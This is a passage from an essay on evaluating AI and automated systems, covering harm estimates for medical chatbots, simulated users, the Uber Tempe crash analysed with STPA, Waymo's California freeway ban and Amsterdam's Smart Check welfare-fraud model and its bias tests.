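There is evidence that the terms could move together. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, which advised seeing a doctor within a day or two in more than half of the emergencies. When the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Family or friends who play down symptoms may also talk the patient out of going to hospital, which would raise both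 p and a. The chatbot's tone may matter as well. *But it sounded confident* describes a survey that varied the accuracy, confidence and disclaimers of a chatbot's replies to see how they affected people's decisions.

The multiplication is exact if assessors measure each term among the people who reached that step. In the invented example, 47.5% of those who received a bad answer followed it, and those who did lost 4.05 days on average, which again gives 38,500. Yun and Bickmore's survey does not provide the first figure because it asked about advice in general, good and bad. Engineers and social researchers can therefore work separately, but they need to use the same cases and report results for each type of case, because combining two overall averages can give a badly wrong estimate even when both are correct.

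Even a careful version of the formula omits some harm. It leaves out cases where a person ignores a correct suggestion, which is how participants in Bean and colleagues' study lost about half of what the chatbots had found. It treats *a* as fixed, although people may check less as they come to trust a system. It also leaves out emotional effects that build up over many conversations.

For the laboratory trial, a "bad" output would be a correct answer to someone who intends harm, and *a* would include the ability to carry out the work. Written tests are a poor measure of that ability. But the harm could be so severe that even a small *a* would matter, and the people most able to do the work are probably also the best at questioning the model.

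### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one language model play the user while another answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces human studies this way. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of emergency triage, language models conducted the interview, played the patient and scored the results, though people also rated some of the results.

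Bean and colleagues tested simulated patients as a substitute for the people in their trial, running 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They also behaved too uniformly, choosing the best course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of action, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's.

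Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, help to explain why. They took a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer and gave that part to 451 people. They then compared 31 simulators with the people. If people show some behaviour at a rate H and a simulator shows it at a rate M, its similarity score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

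For example, a simulator that expresses doubt in 10% of its messages when people do so in 20% would score 67. Zhou and colleagues combined such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 overall, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so they tended to skip the step where many of Bean and colleagues' participants had trouble. They also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. Better general models were not reliably better at imitating users, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

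Information about real people can make simulated users more realistic. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to reproduce participants' initial opinions. All of them also failed to simulate how people changed their minds, though some came close when researchers supplied the real initial opinions. But researchers have to collect those opinions first, and users in one country may not represent users in another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" in its title.

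Simulated users are still useful as a cheap first test. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with a brain bleed to lie down, the developer has found a fault and can fix it without endangering anyone. The developer learns much less from a good score and cannot use it to set a value for a.

### The ethical case for a gate

A person with a sudden headache and a stiff neck may die if she follows a chatbot's bad advice. If a day of written tests would have exposed the fault, nobody can justify leaving her to discover it. This is a reason to require chatbots to pass written tests before people use them, even if studies of users are more informative, because users bear the risk while those studies gather evidence.

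Adam Mahdi, the medical trial's senior author, says AI systems need "rigorous testing with diverse, real users", just as new drugs need clinical trials (mivision, 2026). This would require more than technical tests. The three models in the trial mostly reached the pass mark on the exam questions, so they would have passed an assessment based only on them.

A gate can require tests with people without creating the exposure it is supposed to prevent, because taking part in a study is different from relying on the system. Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill and did not depend on the answers, so even a poor model could do them little harm. The researchers used invented cases for this reason, and they recommend more realistic tests only once models succeed with those. A study with invented cases need not wait for good technical results.

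The next stage might look like a Google study covered in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every conversation and could stop it. They never had to for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. With only 98 patients, zero stops would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, and the study had no comparison group. It is better evidence for running a larger supervised trial than for releasing the chatbot.

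A strict gate can also do harm, because people without a doctor might benefit from a chatbot that a regulator holds back. A chatbot's effect on them should be compared with what they would do otherwise, which is why the medical trial's control group was so useful. A gate also comes late for general-purpose chatbots, which people already use for health questions. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least monthly, without a physician watching. Waiting for technical tests to finish before studying harm would not protect these users.

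Biology raises a different difficulty because most of the people at risk are not participants in the study. Hong and colleagues' participants gave informed consent and had safety training, and an ethics board approved the protocol. These safeguards could not have justified a dangerous experiment, since the participants could not consent on behalf of the public. The researchers therefore used stand-in tasks, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts reviewed the risks of publishing the results. Nobody can ethically test the last steps of the chain, so estimates of the harm will continue to depend on written tests, partial trials like this one and judgement about how their results fit together.

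## Self-driving cars and the safety of whole systems

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads also expose people to risk without their consent. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was being driven by Uber's experimental software while an employee, the "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the death to decisions by the operator, the company, the state and the woman herself, as well as to the software.

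### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the software to handle pedestrians crossing outside one. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and kept switching between those labels and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

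The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the operator time to take over, but she heard no alert when it began. Once it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

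The limit on braking mattered. A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres. Police found that the car could manage about 9 on that road, which gives about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so immediate full braking might not have stopped the car in time, but it would have made the impact much slower.

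The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

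The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk management, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

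### What a test of the software would have found

A tester with access only to the software could have found its main faults by simulating someone pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road. After the crash, Uber ran such a simulation on a newer version of the software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and braked in time. The scenario was easy to foresee. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

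| Factor in the crash | Would a test of the software alone reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Yes, with the right scenario |
| It discarded a person's earlier positions when her label changed | Yes, with the right scenario |
| It paused before braking, and did not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable | Yes, but as behaviour that followed the design |
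| Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking | No, this needs a test of the whole car |
| The operator was looking at her phone | No |
| Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one | No |
| Supervisors rarely checked the recordings of operators | No |
| Arizona did not review test plans | No |
| Bricks on the central reservation looked like a footpath | No |

Uber removed the second operator in the autumn of 2017 to run more cars. A new tablet had made it simpler to record unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of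 road tests.

A separate test of the operator would have been reassuring too. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times with the software in control and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. None of this measured how well she would keep monitoring a car that rarely required her to intervene. The NTSB attributes her distraction to "automation complacency", which researchers have found in settings from factory control rooms to aircraft. People monitor automation badly, and they do worse when it seldom fails, so better software can make the operator less attentive.

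### Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe system

In a component failure analysis, engineers list a system's parts and estimate how each could fail and how often. If an accident requires two parts to fail together, they may multiply the two probabilities. Suppose the software mishandles one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 and the operator misses one in 100. The product is one in 100,000, but it rises to about one in 3,000 if the operator is looking at a phone 34% of the time. Multiplying also assumes that the two failures are independent. The same assumption can make the chain calculation for chatbots wrong, and complacency is a reason to doubt it here.

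Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often multiply probabilities in this way, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry, and "AUC" is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. They argue that a high score like this hides how accidents happen. They consider safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how software, people, organisations and incentives interact, so examining each part alone cannot establish it.

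The idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson did much to shape. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, beginning with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A car that stops whenever its software is unsure would be unreliable as transport but might hurt nobody. Conversely, reliable parts can be unsafe in combination. Uber's radar and Volvo's radar each worked, but the risk of interference between them was one reason Uber switched off the system that might have saved the woman. The one-second pause made sense only if the operator was attentive, but the operator behaved as if the software needed no supervision.

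Leveson also holds, as do Kroll and colleagues, that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Whether the Tempe crash is an example depends on what the components were specified to do. The driving system logged no sensor or system failure, and Uber had not specified that it should anticipate jaywalkers. But the system labelled a person as a vehicle, and the operator did not do the job she had trained for. Chicago's gunshot detector is a clearer example, because its alerts could delay the response to 911 calls even when every sensor worked.

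Kroll and colleagues use the Tempe crash mainly to discuss blame. (They mistakenly describe the victim as a bicyclist, as the software also did.) Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. The term only partly fits the evidence, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Leveson's fourth lesson is more useful because it treats operator error as a product of working conditions, and in this case the operator broke a rule that Uber already knew others were breaking.

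### A short STPA of the Tempe crash

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards, starts with the losses people want to prevent and works back to whoever or whatever controls the conditions that lead to those losses. A component failure analysis instead starts with the parts and traces their effects.

The analyst first names the losses and the hazards. In Tempe, the loss is the death or injury of anyone on or near the road, and the hazard is a car heading for a person with nothing slowing it down. The resulting constraint is that something must brake the car in time whenever it is on course to hit someone.

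She then maps the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. Arizona allows Uber to test. Uber's managers set the rules for the operators and approve the software's design, the operator supervises the software, and the software controls the brakes. Information should travel back from the sensors to the software, from the software to the operator, from the in-car camera to the managers, and from Uber to Arizona.

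Next she looks for unsafe control actions, of which Dobbe lists four kinds: taking an unsafe action, omitting a necessary one, acting at the wrong time, and continuing for too long or stopping too soon. Finally, she asks why each error might happen. Often the cause is that the controller's "process model", its picture of the thing it controls, does not match reality.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Reason | Possible constraint |
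|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does not brake for a person crossing the road | Its model excludes jaywalkers and loses track of people whose label changes | Keep earlier positions and allow for people crossing anywhere |
| Software | Warns the operator too late | It gives no alert when the pause begins | Alert her at once, or remove the pause |
| Operator | Does not take over | She is looking at her phone | Sound an alarm when she looks away |
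| Uber's managers | Remove Volvo's braking and the second operator | They make each decision for its own practical reasons | Remove no safeguard without checking which others remain |
| Uber's managers | Do not enforce the ban on phones | They rarely see what operators do | Review recordings regularly |
| Arizona | Allows tests without reviewing them | It receives no safety plan | Require an application that contains one |

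Uber adopted versions of several of these constraints after the crash. It changed how the software tracks people, removed the pause, kept Volvo's braking on and returned to two operators. It also installed a camera system that chimes and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

An analysis written after a crash benefits from hindsight, whereas engineers should carry out an STPA before anyone is hurt. Even so, Uber knew about the jaywalkers, the phones and the disabled brakes before March 2018. A full STPA would have produced many more rows, mostly about accidents that never happened. STPA also assigns no probabilities, so the managers would still have needed another way to decide which rows were urgent.

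The method can also cover losses that are not physical. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, who used a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that the government's model of the process should have included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health. Officials could then have written constraints to prevent that harm, such as a proper route of appeal. A single STPA can therefore cover both a faulty classifier and the debts of a falsely accused family.

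### Why engineers still have to test the parts

Component tests are still necessary. Kroll and colleagues call testing the parts a "necessary but insufficient precondition for system assessment". This is compatible with Leveson's first lesson, because she is talking about high reliability and they are talking about knowing how the parts behave. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it limited them to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A weak pedestrian detector might be acceptable under such limits with two alert operators, but someone would have to measure how weak it was before choosing the limits.

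The concession gives little support to the precondition claim. Engineers can start an STPA from a sketch, before there is any software to test, and use it to help decide what to test. The first row of the Tempe analysis is a test scenario that Uber needed. The rows about the operator and the managers do not depend on the software passing that test.

STPA also divides a system into parts, although its supporters often criticise other methods for doing so. Dobbe says that AI systems are typically too complex for "divide and conquer" analysis alone. Yet the Tempe table splits the problem among four controllers, and a software engineer, a psychologist and a state official could each work on different rows. Unlike those other methods, an STPA records the instructions and information that pass between the parts. If the psychologist finds that operators' attention fades after 20 minutes, the engineer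 has to reconsider the pause, because it relies on an operator who may no longer be watching. Technical and social assessors can still divide the work, but somebody has to be responsible for passing findings from one row to another.

If the system includes only what its designers control, Uber's analysis would cover the choice of test routes but not the central reservation, where the city later replaced the misleading bricks with rocks.

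### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to run. For a self-driving car, it usually covers the roads, the area, the speed and the weather. Uber's cars in Tempe could drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software did not engage away from the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

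The crash happened inside this domain, on a dry road with street lighting, on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The limits that the NTSB lists cover roads and weather but not how pedestrians behave. The usefulness of a domain therefore depends on which conditions the people who define it think to include.

Still, without a domain, testers have no basis for choosing test cases. A rate of one crash per million miles means little unless we know whether the miles were on freeways or past schools. Khlaaf's 2023 paper defines hazard and risk, and also proposes an operational design domain for general AI models. A developer may release such a model without saying who will use it or for what. Assessors then cannot list its hazards or say what would count as a failure, because a false statement about headaches is harmless in a novel but dangerous in advice to a patient.

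Khlaaf's proposal reverses the order in the precondition claim. To define the domain for a chatbot that gives medical advice, a developer has to find out who will ask, what they will leave out and what they will do with the answer. Engineers need that information before they can choose test messages that resemble real ones. The licensing-exam questions in the British trial of medical advice did not resemble real messages.

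Enforcing a domain is harder for a chatbot than for a car. Uber's software could check its position against a map, but a model cannot reliably tell whether a question about a drug dose comes from a nurse or a teenager. A developer might also define a narrow domain and disclaim responsibility for uses outside it, which Kroll and colleagues count among the industry's habits. People use general chatbots for health advice regardless of the terms of service, so a domain would protect them only if the developer had a duty to keep the model inside it or to assess the outside uses that the developer knows about.

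### Waymo's injury record and the freeway ban

California already regulates driverless taxis by domain. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the conditions in which Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, may operate. A regulatory filing by Waymo includes a map of the domain the DMV approved in November 2025.

Waymo has a good injury record. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82%, and implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo calculates a reduction of 55 crashes, or 95%, which implies about three instead of 58. The exact percentage is uncertain with so few crashes, but even nine would have been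 a reduction of about 84%.

These are the company's own comparisons, and they count crashes regardless of who was at fault. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

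Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following summer it had recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones on freeways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and began restoring them on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

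On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that the incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions that were meant to fix the same problem in May.

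Waymo's injury record and the DMV's ban are consistent because Waymo counted harms, while the DMV acted on a hazard. In STPA terms, Waymo's cars had broken the constraint that they must stay out of places where people are working on the road, and the DMV responded by shrinking the cars' operating domain.

### What a good injury rate leaves unmeasured

An incursion that hurts nobody adds nothing to an injury count, and luck may explain why nobody was hurt. Suppose that each incursion has the same independent chance *p* of injuring someone. The probability that three in a row injure nobody is

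(1 − p)³,

which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 63%. The three harmless incursions on November 5 are therefore almost no evidence that driving into a construction zone is safe.

An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one kind of road. In an earlier edition of its safety data, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets. That comparison does not measure how the cars perform on freeways, where Waymo had offered public rides for only about half a year before the May pause. Even if freeway miles were included, the average would mostly reflect the far more numerous street miles.

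The rate also does not show who bears the risk. A car that drives through the cones at a construction site can endanger workers who get no benefit from the ride. Passengers can also suffer harm that no crash report records. SFist (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, whose Waymo sped through a freeway construction zone in May with police in pursuit: "Genuinely thought we were about to die." If his account is right, the trip would still count as safe when safety is measured by injuries.

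A crash rate per mile does not measure congestion, taxi drivers' incomes, or whether a wheelchair user can get a ride, so those effects need different studies. It also does not account for the extra travel that cheap robotaxis might cause. That is a weak objection for injuries, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, travel would have to rise more than fivefold to cancel the gain, but it is a stronger one for congestion.

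Cars can also get in the way of emergency workers without hitting anyone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state rules that require driverless cars to leave, or stay out of, areas that the authorities restrict during a public safety incident. A rule like this protects firefighters even if the car's software is poor at recognising a fire scene, as long as the instruction reaches the car. Requiring cars to act on lane closure notices could similarly protect construction crews.

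If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they seem to be on city streets, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some of Waymo's passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers. Judging whether it does would require an injury rate for freeways alone and an estimate of how often the cars enter closed lanes. The DMV has asked for narrower evidence. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before they can return to the freeways.

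## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model before and during its pilot

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to find the faults in its Smart Check system before it could hurt anyone, whereas California restricted Waymo's cars after they had driven into closed lanes. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public, and abandoned it after a live pilot in 2023.

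The case is unusually well documented because the city opened the project to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran, returning only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results and notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The main article first appeared in MIT Technology Review and is also available as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

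### What Smart Check predicted

Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check would take over the first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to avoid putting people in debt by paying them money they would later have to repay. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

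The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. It recommended an investigation if the score was above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

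The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned to predict which applications city staff would call "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. It used an investigator's verdict as a proxy for a real error, which put its construct validity in doubt, as with the American health-care score. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records can learn the investigators' own biases. The records were also unrepresentative, because more than half carried the "worthy" label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

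### Four measures of bias in the same model

The model did not use gender, nationality or age, but other facts can act as proxies for them. For example, if migrants have moved house more often, the number of addresses a person has had partly indicates whether they are a migrant. The city therefore compared results between groups and had to decide which results to compare.

Figures published by Lighthouse Reports for the original model show how much this choice matters. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 137 did not deserve an investigation. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly.

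| Measure | Question it answers | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of flagged applicants did nothing to deserve it? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants who don't deserve an investigation does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

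The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

The choice has a drawback that a little algebra brings out. Let *w* be the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, and *r* its false positive rate. The false positive share is then

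F = r × (1 − w).

The published figures imply that *w* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought *F* to 15% for both groups, *r* would have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant with one, even though the model would have been fair by the city's measure. Because *w* comes from investigators' labels, any bias in those labels would also distort the comparison.

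### The first test and the reweighting

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In the first results, from May 2022, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

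The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. Unlike the model's errors, the caseworkers' errors affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. As an invented example, suppose the records hold 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. The developers could count each of those 40 as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as 0.83, so that both groups contribute about 50. Among the remaining applicants, they would count each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to learn proxies for it.

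When the city tested the reweighted model, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The gap in the false discovery rate grew. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference also grew after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal totals for migrants could hide unequal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

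The city had reason to expect trouble with such corrections. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. She compared several fairness formulas and concluded that they don't always do what they are meant to do, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

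### Approval from the experts and refusal from the recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. Only the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, refused to approve it.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work had begun. In March 2022, two months before the test that found bias against migrants, the council advised the city to stop. *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, covers the consultation, in which staff also presented a bias analysis. The council objected that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It considered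 processing so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and some other variables, then continued the project. Elected city council members heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

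### What the pilot found

The city dates the pilot from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first test. The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked.

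Smart Check also sent more people to be investigated than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, because such a large share of the training cases had been suspicious. The original model's figures for Dutch applicants show how this can happen. It caught about 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. If 470 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, those rates give 209 correct flags and 137 wrong ones, but if only 70 do, they give 31 correct flags and about 240 wrong ones. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

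The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they published their code and the underlying totals. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel with the model. If they didn't, the city had to compare the model with results from an earlier period.

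"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. The pilot was large enough to cast doubt on the claim that reweighting had solved the problem, but perhaps too small to show what the new bias was.

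### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. De Zwart advised the city in early November to abandon the model, because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

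According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the project had not met the condition that the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot could have met that condition, since a sample can only put an upper bound on how large a bias might be. Caseworkers could not meet it either, and the city's own test had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping in effect meant going back to caseworkers.

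### The case that staged testing worked

Each stage exposed people to a little more risk than the one before. The first test, which affected nobody's benefits, revealed a strong bias against migrants, and the pilot revealed problems that the first test had missed. The city stopped after about 1,600 applications, whereas Michigan let MiDAS issue tens of thousands of false fraud findings. Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 and paid Deloitte another €35,000. Lighthouse Reports had found much less caution elsewhere. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

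The pilot also shows why passing the first test alone would not have been enough to justify deploying the model. The reweighted model passed by the city's own measure, and the team took that as permission to continue. The team learned only through live use that the result did not carry over to new applicants.

But the harm done in learning this fell on the people in the pilot. A needless investigation can delay money that somebody needs for food. The city judged the pilot by whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed the caseworkers, and neither criterion measures what an investigation does to the person under suspicion. Counting wrong flags by group shows which groups are affected, but finding out how badly requires talking to the people who were flagged.

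### The case for settling the objection first

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of a discriminatory computer system. The council's members had reached their view before the May 2022 test found bias against migrants, and parts of that view did not depend on any test. If it is wrong to profile people because they apply for welfare, it remains wrong when the model is more accurate. The Hague District Court reasoned in a broadly similar way in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a national system for spotting possible welfare fraud. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that the court based its ruling on the right to private life.

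The argument has since gained support. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and wants agencies to stop using it immediately (van Trigt, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who advised the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a milder view in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She thinks profiling could be acceptable in some cases if agencies did it properly, though it might not be worth the expense. She also points out that fairness measures can show a difference between groups but not whether it is justified.

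Questions that no test result could settle can be decided before testing begins. For people who reject all profiling of applicants, no result would make the model acceptable, so the city could have asked its elected council in 2019, in a few meetings, whether to profile applicants at all. If the council had said no, the city would have avoided four years of work. If it had said yes, it could also have decided how much bias it would tolerate, which would have given the pilot a standard that a model could meet.

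Other parts of the objection did need evidence. Van der Vliet recalled that members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them, which depended partly on whether it would reduce needless investigations. The claim of disproportion raises both kinds of question, because the city knew how rare fraud was before it built anything, but not how well a model would find mistakes. The recipients' representatives were therefore right that the city asked the basic question too late, but their objection is a weaker argument against testing a model at all.

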